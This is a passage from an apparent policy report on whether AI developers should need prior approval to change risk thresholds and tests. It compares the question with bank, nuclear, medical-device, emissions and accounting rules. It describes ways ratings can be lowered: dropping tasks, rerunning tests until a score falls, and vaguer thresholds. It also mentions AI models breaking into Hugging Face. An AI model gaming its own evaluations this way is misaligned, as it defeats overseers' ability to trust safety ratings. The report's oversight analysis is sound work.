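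The evidence on delay is mostly qualitative. The EBA gives no average waiting time and no count of pending applications, and the banks that complained have an interest in lighter rules. The EBA also notes that banks cause some of the delay themselves, because their systems may not be ready for a new model. But the EBA speaks for supervisors as well as regulating banks, so its admission that supervisors are overloaded is more persuasive than the banks' complaints.

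Based on the previous three years, the EBA estimated that about 70% fewer changes would need permission if only the numerical tests applied. Roughly seven in ten of the changes that needed permission therefore did so only because of their type. The EBA considered a cut of that size unwarranted, because a redesigned model may produce almost the same total today but a very different one in a recession. It also rejected lower numerical limits, because they would have sent supervisors many changes that did not need their attention.

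The EBA was also more willing to relax the list because other rules now limit how much a bank can gain from its own models. The latest international standards include an output floor which, once fully in force, will keep a bank's risk-weighted assets at or above 72.5% of what the regulators' standard method would give. If the standard method gave €260 billion, the bank's own models could not take the total below €188.5 billion.

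### How far the comparison with AI goes

Banks and frontier developers have similar incentives. Each calculates a figure that determines how much it must spend on safety, and each understands the calculation better than its regulator does. They can also lower the figure in similar ways. JPMorgan replaced a measurement and sorted contracts into categories that produced a lower figure, and a developer can rewrite a test or reinterpret what "High" means. In both industries, a profitable change may also have a sound technical justification.

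*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes AI versions of six mechanisms from international banking rules. One of them, Effective Compute-at-Risk, is a counterpart to risk-weighted assets. It multiplies the computing power used to train a model by two factors between 0 and 1, one for how autonomously the model can act and one for how many people and systems it can affect. A model with an autonomy factor of 0.5 and a reach factor of 0.2 would count for a tenth of its computing power. The higher the result, the more testing and protection the developer would have to provide. The proposal covers only models that developers use internally.

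Mehta concedes that the result would be an estimate, but answers that banks' risk-weighted assets are also estimates and have still proved useful. Unlike this estimate, however, banks' estimates can be checked against outcomes. If a bank gives 10,000 loans a 1% chance of default within a year, about 100 should default. If 180 do, the model was probably too optimistic, or the economy got worse than it assumed. Value at risk is even easier to check, because there is a profit or loss every day. The Senate subcommittee compared JPMorgan's two models with actual results and found the old one much more accurate.

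Regulators have no comparable record for dangerous abilities. If a developer rates a model below High and no catastrophe follows, the rating may have been correct, the safeguards may have worked, or nobody capable of causing a catastrophe may have tried. A year without incidents is therefore weak evidence that the rating was right. An incident can show that a model was more dangerous than its rating implied, as critics argued after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. But the most serious incidents are also the rarest, so regulators could not wait for enough of them to test a threshold.

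A bank's accounts are unreliable if the valuations in them are wrong. JPMorgan's traders had been understating their losses, and in July 2012 the bank had to add $660 million to the portfolio's first-quarter loss. Models of rare events are also hard to check, since a severe recession may come only once in a decade or two. In this respect, banking differs less from AI for these models than for everyday trading losses.

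AI test scores are easier to check than bank risk figures in one respect, because an outsider with access to a saved model can repeat a test as often as necessary, while nobody can rerun last year's loans under the same conditions. Repeated testing can show whether 63 out of 100 was a fair score, but not whether 60 was the right threshold, because that depends on how much harm a model with that score would do in the world.

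Bank supervisors can also measure different kinds of changes in a common unit. They can convert the effects of a new definition of default and a new collateral formula into euros of risk-weighted assets, then apply the same 5% and 15% limits to both. Hacking and biology scores have no common unit. Even within one test, a percentage limit would work badly because most AI safeguards depend on whether a model crosses a threshold, whereas a bank's capital requirement usually rises and falls gradually with the risk figure. In the invented example, removing eight leaked tasks lowered the score by only 3.2 points, yet the model lost its High rating. The same deletion would not change the rating of a model that had solved 95 tasks.

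Another difference is that a bank may use a credit model for years, while tests of AI models can become useless within months. A two-month notice period takes up a small part of a credit model's life, but a review that took several years, as some have in Europe, would finish long after an AI test had stopped being useful.

The EU's tiered rules on model changes protect a starting point that a supervisor has already examined. A bank must use the standard method to calculate its capital requirements until the supervisor approves its own model. In California, New York and Illinois, an AI developer writes its first framework without approval, and regulators have no standard test of dangerous capabilities to use instead of the developer's own framework. If one of those states copied only the rule on changes, it would preserve thresholds that no regulator had judged adequate. A developer would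 also have a reason to set its first thresholds loosely, since it would need permission to loosen them later.

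## How do nuclear, medical-device, emissions and accounting rules handle changes of method?

Like bank supervisors, US nuclear and medical-device regulators and European carbon-emissions regulators first examine an original version, whether of a safety report, a device or a monitoring plan. They differ in how much they let a company change afterwards without asking. No regulator approves a US listed company's choice of accounting method beforehand, and the company's own auditor gives the outside opinion on a change.

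### Nuclear power

A US nuclear plant's final safety analysis report describes its equipment and procedures, the accidents its designers considered, and the calculations that show it could cope with them. Operators replace parts and rewrite procedures all the time, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lets them make many changes on their own under a rule known as 10 CFR 50.59. The current text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes, tests, and experiments*, requires the operator to obtain a licence amendment first if a change would do any of these eight things:

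1. make an accident in the report more frequent, by more than a minimal amount
2. make a malfunction of safety equipment more likely, by more than a minimal amount
3. make the consequences of such an accident worse, by more than a minimal amount
4. make the consequences of such a malfunction worse, by more than a minimal amount
5. create the possibility of a new type of accident
6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a new kind of result
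7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material
8. depart from a method of evaluation described in the report.

An operator also needs an amendment if a change would alter the technical specifications, the operating limits that form part of its licence.

Criteria 7 and 8 can apply when a plant's safety improves in its documents but not in reality. Altering a design limit is like raising an AI test's pass mark, and departing from a method of evaluation is like changing how the test works.

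#### What counts as a departure

An operator may change part of the method in its safety report if the results are "conservative or essentially the same". It may switch to another method if the NRC has approved that method for the intended use.

Suppose the containment, the sealed structure around a reactor, has a design pressure limit of 350 kilopascals, and the method in the safety report predicts that the worst accident would produce 310.

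| What the operator does | New predicted peak | Does criterion 8 require an amendment? |
|---|---|---|
| Changes one assumption | 325 | No, because the result is conservative |
| Changes one assumption | 311 | No, if the difference is within the margin of error |
| Changes one assumption | 280 | Yes |
| Switches to a method the NRC has approved for this use | 280 | No |

A result is conservative here if it makes the plant look less safe than before. The prediction of 325 reduces the margin below the limit, so the operator gains nothing from it. The prediction of 280 increases the apparent margin from 40 to 70 kilopascals even though the structure is no stronger, and the operator might use that increase to justify running the reactor at higher power.

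The words "essentially the same" allow for harmless differences. In comments on guidance for the rule, the NRC gave the example of a plant that moves a calculation from a mainframe to a workstation. The results are essentially the same if they always differ by less than 1% and that difference is within the margin of error for the type of analysis.

This exception would be risky for AI tests, which have much wider margins of error. For example, the invented developer could call its scores of 63% and 59.8% essentially the same, even though only the 63% score makes the model High.

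#### Records

An operator that decides it does not need an amendment must write down why. It must keep records of changes to the plant until the licence ends, and records of changed procedures and of tests for five years. At least every 24 months, it must send the NRC a brief description of each change and a summary of its evaluation.

The NRC might therefore wait almost two years for a report of a change. Its inspectors can examine the records sooner, and the NRC's *Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001) advises them on which changes need a written evaluation and which need approval. The written evaluation helps them because it records the operator's reasoning at the time of the change. OpenAI cited no such record when it explained its clause on misalignment safeguards.

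#### Disputes over the rule

In *Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59*, Thompson (1997), the NRC's acting head of operations, proposed new guidance on which changes need approval, partly because industry practice differed from what NRC staff expected. In *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), the NRC then revised the criteria.

While the NRC was drafting the revision, its advisory committee warned that the criterion on methods could amount to a "zero increase" constraint. In a letter published by the NRC, the committee recommended wording that would permit a minimal departure. The final rule does not include that wording, so operators have less freedom to change a calculation in their favour than to make a change that slightly raises the risk of an accident. The stricter treatment of methods makes sense because a more lenient method can affect every later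 decision based on it, while a small physical change has a limited effect.

The best-known controversy over the rule concerns the San Onofre plant in California. Its operator, Southern California Edison, installed new steam generators in 2010 and 2011 after concluding that the design change as a whole did not need a licence amendment. In January 2012 a tube in one of the generators leaked, and inspectors found unexpected wear in many other tubes. The tubes had vibrated because steam flowed past them faster than the manufacturer's computer model had predicted. Edison closed the plant permanently in 2013.

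The environmental group Friends of the Earth argued that the design should have gone through the amendment process. A review might not have caught the error, since the NRC might have accepted the same computer model. But the case shows the weakness of letting an operator decide whether its own change needs review, because an operator that is wrong about the design will probably also be wrong about whether it needs approval.

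### Medical devices

Prior approval of changes is especially awkward for software that learns from data, because its maker can improve it whenever new data arrive. A company normally needs clearance or approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a medical device, and a significant change can require another application. In 2022 Congress authorised the FDA to approve future changes in advance under a predetermined change control plan.

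The company submits its predetermined change control plan with its application for the device. If the FDA accepts both, the company can later make the changes in the plan without applying again. The law firm Ropes & Gray considers this particularly useful for AI devices that their makers intend to develop over time (*FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2024). The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), was issued in August 2025 and follows a December 2024 version.

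According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the agency recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, explain how the company will develop, validate and implement them, and assess their impact. A hypothetical company that sells software to detect strokes on brain scans might write the following plan.

| Part of the plan | What the company might write |
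|---|---|
| Modifications | Retrain the software on scans from additional hospitals and scanner models |
| Method | Test each new version on 1,000 reserved scans, 400 of which show a stroke. Release it only if it finds at least 368 of the strokes and wrongly flags no more than 60 of the other 600 scans |
| Impact assessment | More false alarms could delay care for other patients, so the plan limits them, and the company can restore the previous version |

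Suppose a retrained version finds 380 strokes but wrongly flags 66 healthy scans. It is better at the main task, but it wrongly flags too many healthy scans to pass the test, so the company can't release it under the plan. The company also can't raise the limit to 70 or remove a few difficult scans, because either step would depart from the plan the FDA accepted. The company and the FDA settled the pass mark before either knew what the new version would score.

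The plan also restricts honest corrections. If the company discovered that ten of the reserved scans had the wrong diagnosis, it would have to check whether removing them required a new application, unless the plan included a procedure for such errors.

Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a modification still requires a new application. It also covers labelling and quality-system duties. It applies to all three main routes to the US market:

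- 510(k) clearance, for devices substantially equivalent to one already on sale
- De Novo classification, for new types of device with low or moderate risk
- premarket approval, for the devices with the highest risk.

If the stroke company retrained its software to detect tumours as well, the change would be outside its plan, so the ordinary rules would apply. The company would probably need to submit a new application because the software would have a new medical purpose. Meanwhile, it could keep selling the version the FDA had already cleared.

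We have little experience with these plans, since the first final guidance for AI devices is only two years old. One foreseeable weakness is that the company decides, at least initially, whether a change fits its plan. Another is that small changes could add up. Each of ten updates could pass the agreed test while the software got steadily worse for a group of patients who were rare in the reserved scans. A plan can reduce this risk by requiring separate results for different groups or fresh test data, but the company and the FDA have to think of that beforehand.

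Plans also work best for changes a company can predict. A hospital scanner may produce similar images for years, so the makers of the stroke software can reasonably describe their next few updates. Frontier developers would find this harder because their tests stop being useful so quickly.

### Emissions trading

Under the EU's emissions trading system, power stations and many factories must surrender one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Many operators calculate their emissions from the fuel they burn and do not measure the gas leaving the chimney. For fuel, the basic calculation is:

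Emissions = fuel burned × emission factor × oxidation factor

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2066* (2018) sets tiers of requirements for determining quantities such as emission factors and oxidation factors, and higher tiers generally require more accurate data. The emission factor is the amount of carbon dioxide released per unit of fuel if all of it burns, and the oxidation factor is the share of the carbon that burns in practice. Each operator describes its methods in a monitoring plan, which a national authority approves.

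A small change in method can save an operator money. Suppose a power station burns 2,000 terajoules of gas a year, with complete combustion. Using a standard factor of 56.1 tonnes of CO2 per terajoule, it reports 112,200 tonnes. If laboratory analysis of its own gas gives a factor of 55.2, it reports 110,400 tonnes. At an illustrative price of €70 per allowance, the 1,800-tonne difference is worth €126,000 a year. The laboratory factor may well be more accurate, but the operator also has a motive to choose samples that produce a low factor.

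#### Significant changes

The operator must notify the authority of any proposed change to its plan, and needs approval for a significant one. The list in Better Regulation's *Article 15 Approval of modifications of the monitoring plan*, a legal database's copy of the EU text, covers the following cases, among others:

- The site moves to another size category, if this requires a different method or changes how large an error counts as material.
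- The site gains or loses its status as an installation with low emissions.
- The sources of emissions change.
- The operator switches between calculating emissions and measuring them.
- The operator applies a different tier.
- The operator changes how it takes samples, analyses them or calibrates its instruments, if this directly affects accuracy.

The power station would need approval because laboratory analysis belongs to a different tier from the standard factor. It would need approval even if the laboratory result were higher and cost it money. The EU list treats any change of tier as significant, whether it raises or lowers the figure, while the NRC's rule exempts a change of method that produces a conservative result. The EU rule is simpler to apply because nobody has to calculate the effect first, but it also requires authorities to review changes that make reports stricter.

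The authority can allow operators to report minor changes together by the end of the year. According to the preamble to the EU rules (available in FAOLEX, a United Nations database of laws), exempting minor changes from formal approval reduces the burden on authorities and operators.

#### Data collected while a request is pending

An operator must keep counting its emissions while it waits for approval of a change to its monitoring plan. Better Regulation's *Article 16 Implementation and record-keeping of modifications* allows it to use the modified plan immediately if it can reasonably assume that the change is not significant, or if the original plan would leave gaps in the data, for example because it omits a new boiler. If the operator is in doubt, it must monitor and report under both plans in parallel. After approval, it uses only the data from the modified plan.

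Suppose a factory changes how it calibrates a gas meter in March and is unsure whether the effect on accuracy makes the change significant. It calculates its emissions under both the old and new procedures until the authority replies in September. This duplicates some work, but the factory has figures for all six months whether the authority accepts or rejects the new procedure.

The UK runs its own emissions trading scheme under an adapted version of these rules. *Modifications to Monitoring and Reporting Regulation 2018* requires operators to notify the regulator at least 14 days before making a significant change or, if that is impossible, as soon as reasonably practicable. *Modifications to Commission Regulation (EU) 2018/2066* requires operators in doubt to keep the results of both methods in their records, so that a regulator can see how much the change affected the total.

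One weakness of the EU rule is that its approval clause sets no deadline for the authority to decide on a significant change, although the authority must say "without undue delay" if it considers a change not significant. Another is that an operator can start using a new method if it reasonably assumes the change is minor, so overconfident operators avoid the double work required of those who are unsure. Little criticism of this approval step has been published, which could mean that it works well or that few people have studied it.

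Parallel calculation is also easier for emissions than for some AI tests. A factory can multiply the same fuel data by two factors with almost no effort. Rescoring a model's existing answers is just as easy, but running the model through two different simulated networks could take a lot of computing power and staff time.

### Accounting

Accounting standards sometimes allow several methods for the same item, and the choice can change a company's reported profit considerably. For example, a company can value its inventory as if it sold its oldest stock first ("first in, first out", or FIFO) or its newest stock first ("last in, first out", or LIFO). When prices rise, LIFO results in higher reported costs and lower reported profits than FIFO.

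In the US, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private body, sets the rules for changing accounting methods. FASB's *Accounting Changes and Error Corrections* (2005) presumes that a company will keep a method once it has adopted it. A company may change only if a new standard requires it or if it can justify the new method as preferable. It must then normally recalculate its figures for earlier periods as if it had always used the new method.

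#### Why earlier figures need to change

Suppose a company buys 100 chairs at $10 each and another 100 at $12, then sells 100 of them at $20. The next year it buys 100 more at $14 and sells 100 at $22. It uses LIFO in the first year and switches to FIFO in the second.

| What the company reports | Profit in year 1 | Profit in year 2 | Apparent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIFO in both years | $800 | $800 | None |
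| FIFO in year 2 only | $800 | $1,000 | 25% |
| FIFO in year 2, with year 1 recalculated | $1,000 | $1,000 | None |

Without the recalculation, the change of method would look like 25% growth. The value of the company's inventory at the end of the first year also rises, from $1,000 to $1,200. The Journal of Accountancy likewise describes a move from LIFO to FIFO as increasing inventory and retained earnings, the profits a company has kept over the years.

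FASB calls this "retrospective application". It reserves "restatement" for correcting errors, such as arithmetic mistakes or misuse of facts that were available at the time. The distinction lets a company improve its method without implying that its old accounts were wrong, and stops it from presenting a correction as an improvement.

Before the 2005 standard, companies making most voluntary changes left their earlier accounts unchanged and put the full accumulated effect into the profit of the year they switched. FASB changed this to make results easier to compare between periods. A 2025 handbook from the accounting firm KPMG shows that retrospective application is still the rule.

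A company can avoid the recalculation only if it is impracticable. Recalculation is impracticable if the company has made every reasonable effort and failed, would have to make assumptions about managers' past intentions that nobody can independently confirm, or would need significant estimates and could not separate what it knew at the time from hindsight. The company then applies the new method from the earliest date it can.

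#### The auditor's letter

A listed company must also file a letter from its independent auditor stating whether the new method is preferable in the circumstances. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Form and Content of and Requirements for Financial Statements*, the letter accompanies the first quarterly report after the change. For fourth-quarter changes, it generally accompanies the annual report, according to staff guidance in the SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual* (2017). Companies do not need a letter when a new standard requires the change.

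The company can therefore start using a new method before anyone outside has seen the letter. In 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies file a new form every six months instead of the quarterly one. If the SEC adopted this and required companies to attach the letter to the new form, investors could wait longer to see the letter.

The SEC's *Codification of Staff Accounting Bulletins* explains how auditors should decide which accounting method is preferable when no official criteria exist. They consider the company's circumstances, including its business plans, and may rely on management's judgement unless it seems unreasonable. For example, an auditor should reject a change justified by a planned major expansion that the company cannot pay for. If the plans later fail, the original justification remains valid, but the company cannot return to the old method unless it shows that this method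 is now preferable.

A company that switched methods and then back within months, as JPMorgan did with its risk model, would have to justify each change separately.

#### Opposite changes, both preferable

Auditors can approve a change of accounting method and also its reverse. In a 1995 letter reproduced by CapEdge, a database of company filings, an auditor discussed a client's switch from FIFO to LIFO inventory accounting. The client considered LIFO preferable because it matched current costs with current revenues more closely when prices were rising. The auditor noted that no authoritative criteria existed for choosing between the two. Many companies later made the opposite switch. Audit Analytics' *Preferability Letters*, a review of about fifteen years of filings, counted 178 companies that abandoned LIFO, 149 of them for FIFO.

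These decisions may all have been reasonable, because companies differ and price trends change. The SEC's staff accept that an auditing firm may support opposite changes by different clients, but they say they must ask questions if the clients' circumstances appear similar. They have also objected to changes when the company and its auditor could not show that the new method was better, and following industry practice is not necessarily enough to show this.

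Soon after the SEC introduced the requirement, the auditing firm Arthur Andersen attacked it in *Request for Action by Commission With Respect to Certain Rules and Pronouncements* (1976). The firm complained that auditors had to pick the better method where professional bodies had failed for years to agree on one. It also pointed out that a method preferable for a company making a change should be equally preferable for a similar company that keeps its old method, yet only the first needs a letter. A letter for one client could therefore damage the credibility of others.

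The SEC (1977) noted in its reply that Andersen had sued without waiting for a decision on its petition. The requirement is still in force, and it still has the problem the firm described, which is that a review of changes alone does not correct a poor original choice.

#### Routine letters and estimates

Audit Analytics found between 57 and 108 letters a year since 2000, which is few given the thousands of listed companies. Many concerned a fairly minor matter, the date of the annual test of whether goodwill has fallen in value. Goodwill is the part of an acquisition's price that exceeds the value of its identifiable assets. Changes to the test date accounted for more than 40% of letters in four of the six most recent years in the review. Whitehouse (2014) reported in December that SEC staff would stop requesting letters for these changes. European bank supervisors are trying to drop routine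 reviews for much the same reason.

Changes in estimates are a more serious gap. If a company spreads the cost of a $1 million machine evenly over its expected life, and raises that estimate from five years to ten at the start, its annual cost falls from $200,000 to $100,000. FASB treats the change as a result of new information, so the company does not restate earlier years or need a preferability letter. Businesses have to revise estimates as they learn more, and reviewing every revision would be impractical. But a company that wants a higher profit has a reason to describe a choice as an estimate, just as an AI developer that wants to avoid a review has a reason to call a change an interpretation.

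The auditor's independence is also limited, because the company pays its fees. However, the auditor has access to the company's records and may face legal liability for its opinions. AI developers sometimes hire outside evaluators too, but no AI law in force requires an evaluator to state whether a new threshold or test is better than the old one.

### The four regimes compared

| Regime | Who decides | What triggers review | Are old figures recalculated? | While a request is pending |
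|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The operator first decides whether it needs approval, and the NRC decides on amendments | Any of eight criteria, or a change to the technical specifications | The rule does not require it | The change must wait |
| Medical devices with a change plan | The FDA approves the plan, and the company then applies it | A change outside the plan that the ordinary rules treat as needing an application | The plan need not provide for it | The existing version can stay on sale |
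| EU emissions trading | The national authority | A significant change to the monitoring plan | Not for earlier years, though two methods may run in parallel | The old plan applies, with exceptions for apparently minor changes and gaps in the data |
| US accounting | The company, with its auditor's opinion | A voluntary change of accounting principle | Yes, unless impracticable | No approval is needed, and the auditor's letter can follow the change |

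## Should developers need approval before changing these figures?

The AI laws now in force are more like the US accounting rules than the EU's emissions rules, because they let a developer change a method before anyone outside has reviewed the change. A prior-approval rule would require the review to come first.

Supporters of government approval have mostly written about permission to train or release a model. Their proposals still matter for thresholds, because a regulator that approves models needs some control over the standards they must meet. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a plan from an advocacy group, would require a licence for training runs above 10²⁵ operations and have an expert board define the thresholds. A developer could ask the board to change a threshold but could not change it alone.

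The Future of Life Institute, another advocacy group, would leave more of the work to developers. Before using more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, a developer would need a national authority to approve its safety plan. Before releasing the model, the developer would also need approval of an assessment showing that the risk of major harm was below an authorised level.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in June for the government to have powers to block or reverse the release of models that fail mandatory tests, according to Turan's *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models* (2026). InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that his plan of November 30 would also allow training or use to be blocked when a model's abilities passed certain limits without matching safeguards. Somebody would then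 have to control changes to those limits.

Other supporters would introduce approval gradually. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that developers first notify the government of planned training runs, later submit risk assessments and eventually, perhaps, obtain approval. *Certified Safe* (2024) favours approval but lists groundwork that has to come first. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) suggests requiring licences only for the riskiest activities, where other kinds of regulation appear inadequate.

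### The case for approval

A developer rates its own models and usually gains from a lower rating. In *From Principles to Rules*, a chapter on regulating frontier AI, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) assume that developers' incentives do not match the public interest. This conflict is a good reason for somebody else to check a change, but it does not show that the check must come before the change, since a regulator could review changes afterwards and punish the bad ones.

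The argument for checking changes first is that a bad one could lead to irreversible harm before it is corrected. If the hypothetical developer had poor reasons for dropping eight tasks, a court might order it to restore the monitoring, but could not undo attacks that the model had already helped with.

Approval is easier to justify for changes that would allow a developer to publish a model's weights, or to guard them less carefully, than for changes affecting a model it can switch off. Once the weights are published, anyone can copy them, and no later order will retrieve the copies. A developer can withdraw a model that customers reach only through its servers. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports, for example, that the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026.

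Approval would also make it harder for a developer to choose a pass mark after seeing the score. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) compares this with medical research, where scientists register in advance what will count as success. But a developer could get much of the same benefit by depositing its tests, scoring rules and pass marks with an outside body before testing began. The deposit would prove when the developer chose a figure, but not that the figure was sound.

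### Objections and replies

Some opponents reject binding rules of any kind. President Trump wrote in September 2026 that strong regulation would drive AI companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress could not rush AI legislation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) recommends testing partnerships with developers and more money for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests models.

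Government testing makes officials less dependent on the developer's figures, but a voluntary partnership would not require a developer to keep a safeguard after lowering a rating. The concern about innovation also applies less to a rule on changes than to a general licence, because a developer that left its thresholds and tests alone would never have to wait for approval.

#### Staff and expertise

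In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) expect technical competence to remain scarce among regulators. A forum post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, predicts that a federal bill introduced in July 2026 would create "an unprepared, underpowered office". Even European bank supervisors, who have decades of experience, have struggled with the number of changes they must approve.

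A regulator could probably manage the number of AI cases. In Zhu's collection, seven developers revised their frameworks 19 times between October 2024 and July 2026, about eleven times a year. The twelve revisions that Zhu traced in full contain 479 material changes, about 40 each. If a regulator reviewed only the changes that weakened, removed or moved a commitment, it would have 230 to review, about 19 per revision. Only 69 of the 479 concerned thresholds and triggers. However, these counts exclude the tests and pass marks in system cards. A single disputed biology test could occupy specialists for weeks.

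ControlAI would fund its proposed regulator through fees from developers. The fees can pay for experts but don't increase the supply of them, and many qualified people have worked for a developer or will do so later. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend outside technical advice and a cooling-off period before staff move between the supervisor and the developer, but concede that the supervisor would still depend on the developer for access and expertise.

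Schuett and colleagues offer a better reply. They assume that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. A regulator reviewing a proposed change makes that kind of judgement, while the developer does the technical work and must explain it. This makes a small office more plausible, though it would still need some specialists.

#### Speed and delayed corrections

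Developers replace models and tests within months, sometimes weeks. A legal deadline for the regulator's decision would limit how long they wait for approval, and they could often apply before they had a final score. Amodei proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and InfoCom reports that Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait. These waits apply to research inside the company, but they suggest that at least one leading developer considers a delay of weeks tolerable. Anthropic's voluntary wait may be shorter because its competitors don't have to wait.

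Applying for approval early doesn't help a developer that discovers a fault only after seeing the results, as with the eight leaked tasks. Requiring approval would delay honest corrections as well as dishonest changes, because the regulator has to investigate before it can tell them apart.

A regulator could reduce this drawback by requiring approval only for ending the monitoring, not for publishing the correction. The developer would publish the new score of 55 out of 92 at once, with its reasons, and keep the monitoring on until the regulator decided. The public would get the better estimate without waiting, but the developer would pay for monitoring that might prove unnecessary.

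This reply fails when the safeguard itself harms users. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wrote in July 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable had returned from its suspension with new guardrails that limited its abilities and more often switched users to weaker models. If such restrictions rested on a faulty test, a slow review would prolong the harm to people using the model to repair security flaws.

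#### Immature tests

The Cato Institute also complained about the US government's vetting of new models that summer, writing that "no one knows what would make them safe enough to release". Developers have similar difficulties. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several announced in 2025 that new models had triggered early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further tests would show a model had crossed a threshold. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that many risk thresholds were implicit in a developer's chosen response and did not rest on measurable evidence of harm.

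In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell consider approval regulation, in which a company must do a minimum amount of testing and then obtain a licence that depends on that testing. They conclude that this system, "simplistically applied", would suit frontier AI badly. The difficulties Carpenter (2024) lists include defining the product and deep uncertainty about the harms.

A regulator reviewing a change has less to decide than one licensing a model. It must judge whether the new method measures the danger at least as well as the old one and whether the evidence justifies removing a safeguard, but it doesn't need to know the correct threshold. Sometimes it won't be able to tell, and the law has to specify what happens then. Requiring prior approval would keep the existing safeguard in place, whereas requiring only later notice would let the developer's new figure take effect. OpenAI already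 favours caution in some uncertain cases when it rates its own models.

Immature tests are therefore a better argument against licensing models than against reviewing changes.

#### Approval as endorsement

Once a regulator has approved a threshold, the developer can tell customers, and perhaps a court, that the government considered it adequate. Officials may also be slow to admit that a threshold they approved was a bad one.

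Legislators could deal with the legal part by keeping companies liable for harm even when a regulator has approved their thresholds, just as Amodei's plan would keep them liable even if they had followed the new safety rules. It is harder to control what the public infers. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect the market to assume that somebody has dealt with the problem even if developers only publish answers to safety questions. A regulator could say that it "does not object" to a change, which claims less than "approves", but many people would miss the difference.

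#### Vague thresholds

An approval requirement gives developers a reason not to publish figures at all. A developer that needs permission to raise a pass mark from 60 to 65 could instead define High as "substantial" hacking ability and decide what that means for each model. Developers have removed numbers even without such a requirement. Google DeepMind removed its "2x", and Zhu found that removing numbers was a recurring pattern in changes to thresholds.

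Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if a law applies only to models with certain dangerous properties, developers have an incentive not to look for those properties. An approval rule could similarly discourage developers from adding new tests if they would later need permission to drop them.

A regulator could treat replacing a number with words as a loosening that needs approval. That would protect the numbers already in frameworks but would not make developers add new ones. To do that, the law would need minimum requirements for a framework's content. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill that the forum post criticises, would require a new official in the Commerce Department to issue such requirements within 180 days and review them every year.

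Schuett and colleagues warn that specific rules can become outdated quickly and encourage box-ticking. They recommend starting with mainly broad principles and close oversight, then adding more specific rules as regulators learn. Some vagueness also reflects honest uncertainty. In an earlier policy quoted by Stelling and colleagues, Anthropic declined to set thresholds for certain abilities in advance because the right thresholds and safeguards were "not clear at present". The objection therefore partly holds, because an approval rule without minimum requirements would probably make frameworks vaguer, and nobody yet knows how precise those requirements can sensibly be.

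### Deciding which changes count

Under the FRONTIER Act, a material modification is "a significant change" to a framework, including a significant change in how the developer assesses, mitigates or manages catastrophic risk under it. The new official would have to write criteria for applying this definition. The definition may cover a new scoring rule in a system card, since scoring is part of the assessment. But the developer would only have to publish its reasons within 30 days after the change, not get approval beforehand.

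Zhu's test of materiality examines the wording of commitments. For an approval rule, it may be more useful to compare the safeguards that a model needs before and after a change. If S_old(m) is the set of safeguards that model m needs under the old rules and S_new(m) is the set it needs under the new rules, then:

- the change is material if S_old(m) and S_new(m) differ for at least one model
- it loosens the rules if at least one model loses a safeguard
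- it tightens the rules if at least one model gains a safeguard.

A change can do both. The result also depends on which models the regulator considers. If every existing model scored below 60, raising the threshold from 60 to 65 would change no current rating, but a future model that scored 62 would fall below the threshold instead of above it. A regulator that looked only at existing models would miss this, so a developer could raise its thresholds before its next release without objection.

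Considering every possible model causes the opposite problem, because even deleting the eight leaked tasks would move some possible models into High and others out of it. Before the deletion, a model is High if it solves at least 60 of the 100 tasks. Afterward, it needs at least 56 of the remaining 92, since 60% of 92 is 55.2.

| Model | Leaked tasks solved, out of 8 | Other tasks solved, out of 92 | Old score | New score | Effect of the deletion |
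|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The invented model | 8 | 55 | 63% | 59.8% | Loses its High rating |
| Another model | 0 | 56 | 56% | 60.9% | Becomes High |

In general, the deletion can remove the rating only from models that solved more than four of the leaked tasks and add it only to models that solved fewer. A regulator could avoid this difficulty by requiring approval for changes that would remove a safeguard from a model the developer has already trained or is training, and prior notice for changes that would affect only later models.

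#### Changes that both tighten and loosen

Zhu traced 306 changes to existing commitments, of which 54 (18%) made a commitment stronger in one respect and weaker in another. A regulator could treat all such mixed changes as loosening, as Zhu did, but a developer that wanted to tighten one part of a threshold and loosen another would then have to delay the tightening until the regulator decided on the loosening.

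Suppose the invented developer lowers its pass mark from 60 to 50 but also requires a High model to be able to move through a network undetected. Model A, which scores 55 and has this ability, becomes High, while Model B, which scores 63 but lacks it, stops being High. Judging whether the new rule is stricter overall requires deciding which model is more dangerous.

The regulator could postpone that decision by requiring, while it considers the change, every safeguard that either version requires, which for each model m is S_old(m) ∪ S_new(m). Both A and B would count as High until the regulator decided. The stricter part of a change would take effect immediately, but the developer would have to run both tests and might briefly need more safeguards than either version requires alone.

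A developer could also lower a score without changing any rule, by rerunning the test until the result fell below 60. A definition of material change would not cover this, so the approved method would need to specify the number of runs and how the developer combines their results.

### Five designs applied to the example

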